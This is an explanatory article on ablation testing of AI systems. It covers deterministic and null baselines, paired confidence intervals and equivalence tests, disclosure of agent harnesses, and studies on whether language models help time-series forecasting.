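# Testing whether an AI component adds anything over a deterministic baseline

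## How to tell whether a model contributes to a system's score

Many systems called AI combine a trained model with an ordinary program. The model proposes something, such as an answer or a plan, and the program runs a search, or checks, repairs or overrides the proposal. Researchers can't tell from the whole system's score how much the model contributed, so they run the same test again with the model removed or replaced by something simpler.

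In an invented example, a shop receives support tickets by e-mail and sends each one to its billing, delivery, technical or accounts team. A language model reads the ticket and proposes a label. A short program then searches the ticket for certain strings. If it finds an invoice number, it sets the label to "billing" whatever the model proposed. A tracking number sets it to "delivery", and a few dozen more rules work the same way. If no rule applies, the program keeps the model's label. The shop's staff have sorted 1,000 old tickets by hand, and the system's labels match theirs on 910, so it scores 91%.

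### The parts and the formula

The language model here is the *AI component*, the trained model whose contribution is in question. The *harness* is all the code and prompts that determine what the model sees, which tools it has and what happens to its output. The correcting rules are a *safety wrapper*, the part of a harness that blocks, repairs or replaces outputs that break a rule.

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system, keeps the rest fixed and measures the change. The size of that change is the part's *marginal contribution*:

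Δ = S(full system) − S(system with the component removed or replaced)

S stands for whatever score the test uses. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, use the same formula for an agent that plays Battleship, and specify that any replacement be a "neutral substitute". Δ describes one component in one system compared with one substitute, and it can change considerably with a different substitute or different code around the model. The formula also assumes that the component can be removed without changing how the other parts work. Jung and Son point out that if a single prompt has the model track the situation, plan and revise all at once, deleting one job from the prompt also changes how the model does the others.

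### What goes in the model's place

A *non-AI control* is a version of the system, or a rival system, that does the same task without the AI component. The usual choices run roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Control | In the ticket pipeline | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Tickets that no rule covers stay unsorted | Does the system need anything in that position? |
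| Constant or do-nothing answer | Every ticket starts as "billing" | How much of the score comes free with the test? |
| Random proposer | A program draws one of the four labels by lot | Are the model's choices better than arbitrary ones? |
| Hand-written rule | Staff write a keyword list for the remaining tickets | Could a person's knowledge, written down once, do the job? |
| Best classical method | A tuned statistical classifier counts words | Does the model beat the strongest known alternative? |

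A *null component* is a stand-in with no skill, such as one that gives a constant output, does nothing or acts at random. Null components can still score well. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested an agent that returned empty replies on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on the language model GPT-4o, because some of the customers' requests were deliberately impossible and the test counted an untouched database as success. Their checklist for benchmark builders includes baseline comparisons. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer agent benchmark, the do-nothing agent passed 0 of 397 tasks, which is the desired result.

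The order in the table is only a rule of thumb. In *Hybrid LLM-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents for Complex Sequential Decision Tasks* (2026), a language model set intermediate goals for a second, trained agent. The full system succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 61% without these goals and 39% with random ones. Because random goals did worse than none, the language model's contribution is 17 percentage points measured against deletion but 39 against the random control. Reporting only the second figure would more than double the apparent effect.

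A random control uses no AI, but it is not a *deterministic baseline*, which follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. A random proposer gives new labels, and a new score, on every run unless the seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence, is fixed. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) has a random control with a fixed seed for each event, so repeat runs use the same random replacements. The draw from a single seed may still be atypical, so several seeds are better than one.

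Sometimes even the stronger controls lose to the AI component. In *LEGION* (2026), language-model agents clearly beat fixed playbooks on simulated security investigations, which is evidence that those tasks need more than rule-following. But a classical control can also lose because its inputs are poor. In *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks*, Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara (2026) examined a neural network whose developers had compared it with a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The forest's only input was a "fingerprint" of which substructures a molecule contains. With a table of computed chemical properties instead, a random forest beat the network's published score for predicting solubility.

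Replacing a part can also change more than the researcher intended. For instance, adding a written plan to a model's prompt provides guidance but also makes the prompt longer. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) controlled for length by comparing real plans with shuffled policy text of the same word count. The real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points, a gain that length cannot explain.

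### Testing the model with and without the code

Removing the model from the finished system shows what it adds to the rules, but not what it could do without them. To learn that, researchers need to test both the model and a null component, each with and without the rules. In the shop's case, the null component always answers "billing".

| | Without the rules | With the rules | Gain from the rules |
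|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| Language model | 84% | 91% | 7 points |
| Gain from the model | 54 points | 1 point | |

The model adds 54 points alone but only 1 point in the finished system. The rules overwrite the model's label on 850 of the 1,000 tickets, whether it is right or wrong, so its labels affect the score on only the other 150. In this effect, called *masking*, a safety wrapper makes a good component and a bad one score almost the same.

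The gap between the two gains, 1 − 54 = −53 points, is the *interaction*. Some papers halve this number, as *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) does in its formulas for medical trials. An interaction this large makes the average gains misleading. The model's average gain is 27.5 points, which is far from its gain in either column, and the rules' average gain is 33.5. Talkhan and colleagues, who use the same design to separate the effect of a model from that of its input data, apply a sensible test. They say one factor contributes more, whichever is added first, only if the difference between the average gains exceeds the size of the interaction, ignoring its sign. Here the difference is 6 and the interaction is 53, so the model and the rules should not be ranked.

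Real systems show the same pattern. *NetAgent* (2026) describes a system that detects web attacks and scores it by F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Removing the system's store of attack knowledge lowered F1 by 5.39 points when other detection tools were available and by 68.94 points in a setting without supervision. Replacing the model that writes and runs its code with a much smaller one lowered F1 by 0.06 points, because the surrounding code caught the extra errors. However, components do not always interact strongly. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five agent components on a question-answering test, and adding up the separate effects predicted the scores better than a formula with interaction terms.

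### Is a one-point difference real?

The shop's model adds one percentage point, or ten tickets in a thousand, which could be luck. Both versions sorted the same tickets, so their results should be compared ticket by ticket, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends for comparing language models.

Suppose both versions are right on 880 tickets and both wrong on 70. On 30 tickets only the full system is right (call this number f, for fixes), and on 20 only the constant-answer version is right (b, for breaks). With N tickets in all,

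Δ = (f − b)/N = (30 − 20)/1,000 = 1.0 point

standard error = √[((f + b)/N − Δ²)/N] ≈ 0.71 points

A 95% confidence interval is Δ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here −0.4 to +2.4 points, which includes zero. If the shop had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tickets, the interval would have been −1.6 to +3.6. Pairing narrows it because tickets that are easy or hard for both versions cancel out. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. It drops the 950 tickets on which the versions agree and compares the 30–20 split on the rest with 50 tosses of a fair coin, which would split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

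The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the model adds nothing. The interval still contains a gain of two points, and a smaller test would have given a wider interval and an even less significant result. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned medical researchers against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. A test can rule out differences large enough to matter, provided someone has specified how large that is, but it cannot confirm a difference of exactly zero.

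Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting that margin before the experiment, at the smallest effect anyone would care about. The shop can calculate it from its costs. If the model costs $60 per thousand tickets and each misrouted ticket costs $3 of staff time, the model breaks even when it prevents 20 misroutings per thousand tickets, so the margin δ is 2 percentage points.

The usual significance test assumes there is no difference and tries to reject that. An *equivalence test* assumes the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other, and tries to reject both possibilities, each at the 5% level. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −δ and +δ. The shop's 90% interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.71,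 or −0.2 to +2.2 points. Because it extends past 2, the thousand tickets have not shown equivalence. They have not shown a difference either, so the result to report is "undecided".

If the staff sort 3,000 more tickets, with the same proportions of fixes and breaks, the 95% interval shrinks to between 0.3 and 1.7 points, and the 90% interval to between 0.4 and 1.6. The model does add something, but less than the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar result for two models' ratings on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval of +0.002 to +0.229 inside a margin of ±0.25.

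The equivalence margin has to be set first because the verdict can depend entirely on it. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutoring, the same data showed 3 of 15 pairs of conditions to be equivalent at a margin of 5 points and all 15 at a margin of 10 points.

Test runs need repeating too, because adding test items doesn't remove the variation between runs. A language model may label the same ticket differently on a second run, and a retrained model will differ from the first. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods whose scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, using a margin of 0.01 for equivalence. With two training runs per method, the chance of showing that the methods were equivalent was about 3%. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

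### Equal budgets and tests that are too easy

Suppose the shop lets its model propose five labels per ticket and keeps the one that passes the most checks. A control with only one try would then be at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with language models. *Matched compute* means giving the compared systems the same number of model calls or attempts, or the same running time. A control without a model makes no model calls, so it is natural to match attempts or time instead. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), which is about tuning software settings, random search measures 24 configurations, the same total as a language-model method in the comparison.

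A system's advantage can disappear when simpler methods get the same budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine mathematical problems, with $20 per problem for each method. Sampling programs from a language model in a few simple rounds equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on six of them. Because these baselines also call a language model, the result is evidence about the system built around the model, not about the model itself. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that one agent did at least as well as teams of agents with the same allowance of reasoning text, except at the smallest allowance.

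Giving rivals the same budget does not always erase a system's lead. The system in *EvoMAS* (2026), which designs teams of agents, kept a 7.7-point lead on a software-repair test after its rivals received the same budget. Comparing systems at only one budget is also not enough. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a search strategy that looked worst with one starting program and best with forty.

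A test can also be too easy to show a model's contribution. If the shop's test set held only tickets with invoice numbers, every version would score close to 100% and Δ would be about zero, however good the model. This *ceiling effect* is common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) judged 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks saturated, meaning that the top models score near the observed maximum and the test can no longer reliably separate them. The remedy is to compare the versions on cases where they can differ. On the 150 tickets that no rule covers, the shop's model is right on 65 and the constant answer on 55, so the ten-ticket difference is a gap of nearly seven percentage points, instead of one on the full test set.

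### Adding something, adding enough, and being capable

Δ measures what the model adds to this system, on these tickets, compared with this control. On the shop's 4,000 tickets, the model adds somewhere between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

Whether the component adds enough to justify its cost also depends on prices. At $60 per thousand tickets, it does not. At $30, the break-even gain falls to one point, which is the middle of the interval, so the answer is again uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculate the net benefit as the value of the extra successes, plus the losses avoided by preventing errors, minus the added running cost. A component that barely changes the success rate can therefore still pay for itself if it prevents expensive mistakes.

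The finished pipeline can show very little about whether the model is capable in general. The shop's model sorts 84% of tickets correctly without any rules, and a business whose customers never quote an invoice number might find it indispensable. Jung and Son make the same distinction about their Battleship agent. The language model contributed little to it, but they say explicitly that this does not make such models unhelpful elsewhere.

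## What researchers are expected to remove, compare and report

Readers of a machine-learning paper expect its authors to test the new parts of a system separately and to compare the whole system with a simpler method tuned just as carefully. Researchers were asking for both before language-model agents became common. Some now also want a full description of an agent's harness, the code around the model, because the same model can score very differently with a different harness.

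### Complaints about unexplained gains

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that too many papers made several changes to a system at once without proper ablations. Sometimes a single change had produced the whole improvement, but readers came away believing that all the changes were necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that peer review was partly responsible, since reviewers reward technical novelty.

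Weak baselines can also create the appearance of progress. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of improvements that earlier papers had credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the training settings. When Melis and colleagues tuned every design equally, a standard one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite a reading comprehension test in which 73% of the questions required only one sentence of the article, and simple classifiers beat the elaborate networks that researchers had tried before. Researchers discovered this by studying the test and building a stronger baseline, not through an ablation.

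Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and add that it can take too much computing time. Checking how a system handles altered inputs, or reading its errors, can be just as informative. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) supported the growing calls for ablations and better-tuned baselines, but objected that these calls neglected experiments on which data to use and what to predict.

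The recommendation later became firmer. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021), a guide to common errors in machine-learning projects, calls it "imperative" to include ablations of each component "whenever possible" and to test baselines and new models in comparable settings. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) similarly argued for controlling costs when comparing agent designs, as Wang and Huang (2026) note in *Mingbird*, a paper about agents that run on small models.

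Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks requires measures of statistical significance, guidance on interpreting results and "appropriate baseline comparisons". They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. None met every reporting criterion, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. These results do not show how often a baseline is missing, because they combine baselines with other requirements such as open code, and they cover benchmarks rather than the papers that use them.

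### The score for doing nothing

The empty-reply agent's 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks equals the share of those tasks that are deliberately impossible. On the retail tasks, that share is 6%. The control therefore measured the mix of tasks in the test. The GPT-4o agent's 35% could include many tasks that empty replies would also have passed. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks, instead of a single score, would show how many.

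Testing one null component does not find every task that an agent can pass without solving it. An agent that prints the whole database passes another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, because the test only looks for the right text somewhere in the reply. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested an empty submission and the reference solution on their 642 programming tasks. The empty submission failed every task and the reference solution passed every task, so an agent can, in principle, score 100%.

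Doing nothing is a harder control to beat when it is often the right decision. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) compared six systems for advising students, using the records of 800 Open University students. At four points in the course, each system chose whether to arrange a tutor call, send study material, send a reminder, reduce the student's workload or do nothing. Each system's score was the share of its choices that matched a hand-written rule based on the student's final result, which no system could see.

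Doing nothing appears as a reference row rather than as one of the six systems. The row gives the score for always choosing the most common answer. On day 56 that answer was "no action", and none of the three systems that left the decision to GPT-4o beat its score.

| Who decides on day 56 | Choices that match the rule |
|---|---|
| Nobody: always "no action" | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved text | 67.2% |
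| GPT-4o with database access | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o with a compact student record | 51.9% |
| XGBoost, a trained classifier | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt rewritten afterwards | 87.8% |

Atkinson's paper gives two figures for how often GPT-4o agreed with the rule when given the compact record, 51.9% in the text and 89.8% in the main table. The higher figure conflicts with the paper's intervention rates. GPT-4o recommended action for 73.5% of students and the rule for 29.9%, so they must have disagreed about at least 43.6% of students and agreed about at most 56.4%. The day-14 results are even less consistent. The rule recommends action for 10.3% of students in one table, but tutor calls alone for 93.0% in another, so it is safer to set that day aside.

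The comparison also favours the classifier. XGBoost was trained on the records of 2,240 students, labelled by the rule itself, while GPT-4o got no examples of the rule's decisions. After seeing the first results, Atkinson gave GPT-4o explicit criteria, some examples and a less random setting, and it then beat doing nothing by almost 18 points. Atkinson argues that the tendency to intervene is built into language models and that prompts cannot reliably correct it. But the new prompt made a large correction on day 56, from an excess of 28 percentage points to a shortfall of about 6. Atkinson also runs the company that develops one of the competing systems, though not XGBoost.

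Whether GPT-4o beats a control that always does nothing depends on the measure. The control matches the rule for 70% of students, more than either version of GPT-4o, but helps none of the other 30%. Macro-F1 scores each of the five actions separately and averages the scores. The control gets zero for the four actions it never chooses, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 20%. Both versions of GPT-4o beat it on this measure, averaging 37% with retrieved text and 31% with database access.

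The tendency is probably not limited to Atkinson's data. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language-model tutors stepped in early and often, even when the student would have found the answer alone, while human tutors waited longer.

### The case for disclosing the harness

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, so an agent's score depends on both. Leaderboards for agents usually list only the model and the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that scores on long tasks are not a valid way to compare models unless researchers say which harness they used.

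Changing the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can change the score substantially even when the model stays the same. On SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents repair real software, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models on the standard harness. On a smaller programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with a harness called SWE-Agent and 34% with a more general one.

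Small models may depend on the harness even more. Wang and Huang gave the same tasks to a model small enough to run on a laptop, and it scored 0.821 out of 1 with their own harness and 0.271 with the best of three others. The other harnesses mostly failed by stopping early. Of their 54 runs with this model, 53 ended within two minutes, although they had at least ninety minutes.

These examples show that harnesses matter, but the products differ in too many ways to show which part makes the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 programming tasks, testing each combination twice. The minimal harness could not retry failed steps or check results. The improved one added retries and better control of what the model sees, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

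| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Averaged over the grid, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

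That ratio depends partly on which models and harnesses the researchers tested. They picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard and compared a deliberately bare harness with a well-equipped one. They say the ratio is not universal and limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. They also count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swap ranks when the harness changes. Three of those six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one run in 200.

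Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card", a structured description of the tools, limits, memory, retry rules, checks and permissions around the model. For comparing models, they recommend either using one harness for all of them or testing at least two models with at least two harnesses. They accept that separating the model from its harness is artificial for someone choosing a product, because customers buy the whole agent, but not for a leaderboard that people read as a ranking of models. A standard harness would make the comparison fair in one sense, but the ranking would hold only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others.

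Wang and Huang cite Agentless as showing that a narrow design can outperform agent loops. Agentless takes a language model through a fixed procedure for repairing software, instead of letting it select the next step. It still calls a language model, so it is not a non-AI control. Its success is evidence against giving the model so much control over the procedure, but does not suggest that the model is unnecessary.

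### Why a larger study found almost no effect

Dan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They ran three models with three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs.

The percentages are so low partly because they describe single attempts, whose success depends heavily on the task and on luck. Zhang and colleagues compare average scores, in which much of that variation cancels out. Their results can be converted to the single-attempt measure. The average success rate in their grid is 58%, and the three harnesses average 53.2%, 58.0% and 63.2%.

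variance of a single pass-or-fail result = 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.243

variance between the harness averages ≈ 0.00167

harness's share = 0.00167 / 0.243 ≈ 0.7%

Even in the study that found the harness dominant, the harness explains less than 1% of the variance in single results. The full harness still beat the minimal one by ten points on average in that study, so a small share of the variance does not mean a small effect on the score.

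The next table applies both measures to both studies, using their published scores. The first two rows are in squared percentage points.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between harnesses | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| Average variance between models | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| Harness's share of single results | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Model's share of single results | 0.02% | 2.7% |

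The choice of measure is only part of the explanation, because in the second study the model matters more than the harness on either measure. Much of that difference comes from Inkling, which solved between 84% and 92% of the tasks, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 96% and 98% with every harness. Without Inkling, the variance is about 0.4 between harnesses and 0.5 between models. These are nearly equal, which fits the restriction to models of similar ability.

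The scaffolds were also more alike in how well they worked. Dan and colleagues used three working products and didn't strip any of them down for the experiment. Two of the models had almost no room to improve, whereas scores in the smaller study ranged from 52% to 66%. On the 51 hardest tasks, where there was more room to improve, Inkling solved 21 with the Pi scaffold and 32 with OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues' results therefore still support disclosing the scaffold. Inkling would trail GLM-5.3 by 12.5 points on a leaderboard that used Pi and by 4.8 points on one that used OpenCode. Token use also varied. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with another scaffold, mini-swe-agent.

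Every cell in both grids contains a capable language model, so neither experiment measures what a model adds over having no model. A large harness effect in such a grid means that the choice between good models matters less than the code around them, but a random or do-nothing component in the model's place might still score close to zero.

### Testing the ordinary code with the model switched off

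*Layer-isolated testing* examines one piece of ordinary code at a time, without calling the model, and gives the same result on every run. For example, the shop from the previous section could give its correcting rules a ticket with an invoice number and check that they set the label to "billing".

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, built such tests for an agent that takes food and drink orders. They divided its code into layers, such as the part that matches a customer's words to menu items and the part that recalculates prices. Of their 238 test cases, 225 run in 2.4 seconds, while a live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. The team can therefore test the code after every change without waiting for the model.

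To find out whether the tests would locate a fault, the researchers broke seven layers, one at a time. Disabling the filter that rejects irrelevant requests lowered the overall pass rate by only 1.7 points, which a team could easily dismiss, but it lowered the pass rate on the cases written for that filter by 36 points. Five other faults lowered the overall rate by 4.2 to 5.9 points and the rate on the cases written for the broken layer by 25 to 91 points. Breaking the menu matching lowered the overall rate by 26 points, because many other layers use its output.

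Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that a test written for a layer ought to fail when that layer breaks. The more useful finding is that most other tests kept passing, so the cause could be identified from the failures. The pattern held for a second menu, from Starbucks in Singapore, although the researchers again chose the faults themselves.

Unplanned faults were harder to catch. The team put two real bugs from the agent's history back into the code, and no test failed. In another incident, the agent failed to place about half of the orders that customers had explicitly confirmed. The faulty code was in one of four layers that had no tests. The system lists such layers as "uncovered" instead of giving them a perfect score. A passing test shows only that the code still behaves as it did when the team recorded the expected results, which could have been wrong from the start.

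Layer-isolated testing keeps the model off and shows exactly what the rules do to a given input, which helps researchers explain an ablation result. It does not produce a Δ for the model, because the remaining code never performs the whole task and there is no system score to subtract. It also cannot test anything the model has to write, such as a reply in the company's tone of voice.

Ablations also need a check that the intended change took effect. Zhang, Wang and Lei's program confirms this for each deliberate fault and discards any that changed nothing. Wang and Huang found a defective ablation switch in their own harness, which removed one branch of its safeguard against repeated actions. Their 625 automated tests had missed it. They also built tasks to trigger individual mechanisms, but three of the mechanisms never activated. Removing a part that was inactive during the test makes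 no difference to the result, even though the part may be useful elsewhere.

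## Forecasting time series with and without the language model

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity use, and forecasting means predicting the next measurements. Language models learn to continue sequences of words, so several research teams have tried using them to continue sequences of numbers. Two studies have since removed the language model from such systems and reached opposite conclusions about whether it helped.

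### How a text model forecasts numbers

Inside a language model, each word or part of a word is a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. A forecasting system has to turn measurements into vectors of the same length, and later turn the model's output back into measurements. It usually works like this:

1. The system rescales the recent readings, say the last 512 hours, to an average of zero and a standard spread.
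2. It cuts them into *patches*, short runs of consecutive readings, for example 32 hours each.
3. A small network called the encoder converts each patch into a vector, and the language model processes these vectors as if they were words.
4. A last layer, the projection, converts the model's output into a forecast, for example the next 96 hours, and the system undoes the rescaling.

The encoder and the projection start with random weights, so researchers have to train them on time series regardless of what is placed between them. An ablation tests whether the language model improves on the forecasts these two parts produce without it.

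In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) ran that test on three popular systems, each of which adapts its language model differently.

| System | Language model | Training inside the language model |
|---|---|---|
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2 | Only the position and normalisation settings |
| Time-LLM | LLaMA | None |
| CALF | GPT-2 | Small add-on matrices; the original weights stay fixed |

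Time-LLM also rewrites each patch as a mixture of the model's own word vectors and adds a description of the data. CALF makes one vector for each variable, such as each sensor, instead of one for each patch.

### Deleting or replacing the model

Tan and colleagues built three ablated versions of each system. The first deletes the language model, so the encoder's output goes straight to the projection. The second replaces the language model with a single attention layer, which updates each vector with a weighted mix of the others. The third replaces it with one transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a small network. Language models are stacks of these blocks. The researchers trained the replacements from random weights, together with the rest of the system.

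They used 13 datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather, flu cases and exchange rates, and two measures of error:

MAE = average of |actual − forecast|

MSE = average of (actual − forecast)²

Tan and colleagues compared each system with its ablated versions on 13 datasets using two error measures, which made 26 comparisons per system. One of the measures, mean squared error (MSE), gives more weight to large misses. An ablated version had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. The ablated versions also trained much faster. On the weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes and its ablated versions took about two minutes each. Tan and colleagues concluded that the language models did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

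### Three chances to win

The cost difference is not in doubt, but the counts of 26, 22 and 19 look stronger than they are. A "win" means the lowest error among four versions, and the counts add together the wins of all three ablations. If the four versions were equally good and each was equally likely to come out lowest, one of the ablations would win three quarters of the time:

expected wins = 26 × 3/4 = 19.5

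OneFitsAll's 19 is therefore what chance alone would give. (Two of the 19 are ties in the published table, which rounds the errors.) For CALF, chance would produce 22 or more wins about 18% of the time if all 26 comparisons were independent. The true probability is higher, because the two measures usually agree on the same dataset. Time-LLM's 26 wins out of 26 are harder to attribute to chance. If each dataset is counted only once, the probability of winning on all 13 is 0.75¹³, or about 2.4%.

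The three-quarters figure is approximate. If the ablations resemble one another more than they resemble the original, they will tend to beat it or lose to it together, and the expected share falls towards a half. It is simpler to pick one control in advance and count only its wins. The last two rows below do this with the published averages and leave out ties.

| Control | Expected if equally good | Time-LLM | CALF | OneFitsAll |
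|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three ablations | 19.5 | 26 | 22 | 19 |
| Deletion only | 13 | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Attention layer only | 13 | 19 | 10 | 10 |

OneFitsAll performs about equally well with and without its language model. The version without it wins 13 comparisons, loses 11 and ties two. CALF does somewhat better without its language model, but more often than not does worse when an attention layer replaces it. Only Time-LLM loses more often than it wins against both the version with no language model and the version with an attention layer.

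Another weakness of the Time-LLM result is that when Tan and colleagues reran the system, its errors were higher than in the original Time-LLM paper for 15 of the 16 reported figures. Against the original figures, the best ablation has lower errors in five comparisons, ties in two and has higher errors in nine. Tan and colleagues also kept the original settings for the language-model systems but adjusted the learning rate or batch size for some ablations, which may have given the ablations an advantage. The original figures come from another team's run, so comparing against them is imperfect too, but they give reason to doubt the "26 out of 26" result.

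Counting wins also hides their size. Deleting GPT-2 from OneFitsAll raised the MAE by 7% on the weather data and 8% on the flu data, but lowered the MSE by 12% on a dataset of cash withdrawals. The single attention layer, used in place of GPT-2, removed nearly all of the added error on weather and did better than GPT-2 on flu. On these two datasets, the system does seem to need something to combine information from different patches, and it took the replacement test to show that this need not be a language model.

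### Random weights, shuffled readings and little data

Tan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2's training on text made any difference in CALF. They compared GPT-2's usual weights with random ones, and either trained each version further on time series or left it frozen. Among these four versions, tested on eight datasets, the trained version with random weights had the lowest error in eight of 16 comparisons, and the trained version with the usual weights in three. When only those two are compared, the random version had the lower error in only nine of the 16. The two also differed in more than their starting weights, because the researchers trained all the weights of the random version but only the add-on matrices of the other.

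Of the two frozen versions, however, the one with GPT-2's pretrained weights beat the one with random weights in 14 of 16 comparisons, though by no more than about 3%. So learning from text did help the model forecast, but training on time series removed that advantage.

A model that uses the order of its inputs should do badly when they are shuffled. Shuffling all the readings in a dataset from electricity transformers raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and its ablations' errors by 50% to 56%. Tan and colleagues take such results as a sign that the language models have no special ability to represent order. The flu data are an exception for Time-LLM, whose error rose by 99%, compared with 73% to 77% for its ablations.

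The last test used only 10% of the training data, since a model with prior knowledge should need fewer examples. Time-LLM did better with its language model than without it in seven of 14 comparisons, worse in six and the same in one. CALF did worse with its language model in 12 of 14.

### A larger study finds a benefit

*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests were too small and narrow to show what a language model can do. Most earlier studies trained a separate system for each dataset and tested it on later readings from the same source. Qiu and colleagues collected 62 datasets with over 8 billion observations. They trained one system on 55 of them, then tested it on unused parts of 10 of those datasets and on seven datasets left out of training.

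The researchers used GPT-2 with all its layers and connected it in two ways. In *pre-alignment*, the system rewrote each patch as a mixture of word vectors before passing it to the language model, whose weights stayed frozen. In *post-alignment*, the researchers trained the language model's weights on time series. Each design had one version with GPT-2's *pretrained* weights, one with random weights and one with no language model.

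| Pretrained version has the lowest error | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-alignment | 6 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Post-alignment | 7 of 10 | 5 of 7 |

These counts, like the earlier ones, need to be compared with chance. If the three versions were equally good, the pretrained one would come first about a third of the time, or on 5.7 of the 17 datasets. It came first on 12 under both designs. Under pre-alignment the random version never came first, so the closer comparison is between the pretrained version and deletion. If those two were equally good, the pretrained version would come first on 12 or more of the 17 datasets about 7% of the time. The count favours the language model but is not conclusive.

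The sizes of the differences fit the claim that language models help most on unfamiliar data. Under pre-alignment, the pretrained version's MAE was lower than the deleted version's by a median of 5% on the unseen datasets and under 2% on the familiar ones. The largest gain was 31%, on NASDAQ share prices, but that dataset has only 1,244 time steps. The system reads 512 steps and forecasts up to 720, so at the longest range there are at most 13 test windows, which overlap almost entirely. Excluding NASDAQ, the average MSE on unseen data is still 15% lower with the language model.

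Qiu and colleagues also found that the pretrained weights helped most on datasets where the distribution of values drifts over time, and they saw the same pattern in artificial series in which they controlled the drift. In another experiment, they trained a switch that could send each patch through the language model or around it. The switch sent only 14% to 21% of patches through the model on the four familiar datasets where deletion had worked better, compared with 65% to 84% on the unseen datasets. However, its choices do not always show whether the model helps, since it sent 78% of patches through the model on one set of plant sap measurements where deletion gave a lower error.

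Part of the benefit comes from a text prompt that names the dataset, describes its subject and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the recent readings. The version without a language model cannot process the prompt. The table shows the average MSE under pre-alignment.

| Version | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with prompt | 0.471 | 0.524 |
| Language model without prompt | 0.488 | 0.673 |
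| No language model | 0.493 | 0.761 |

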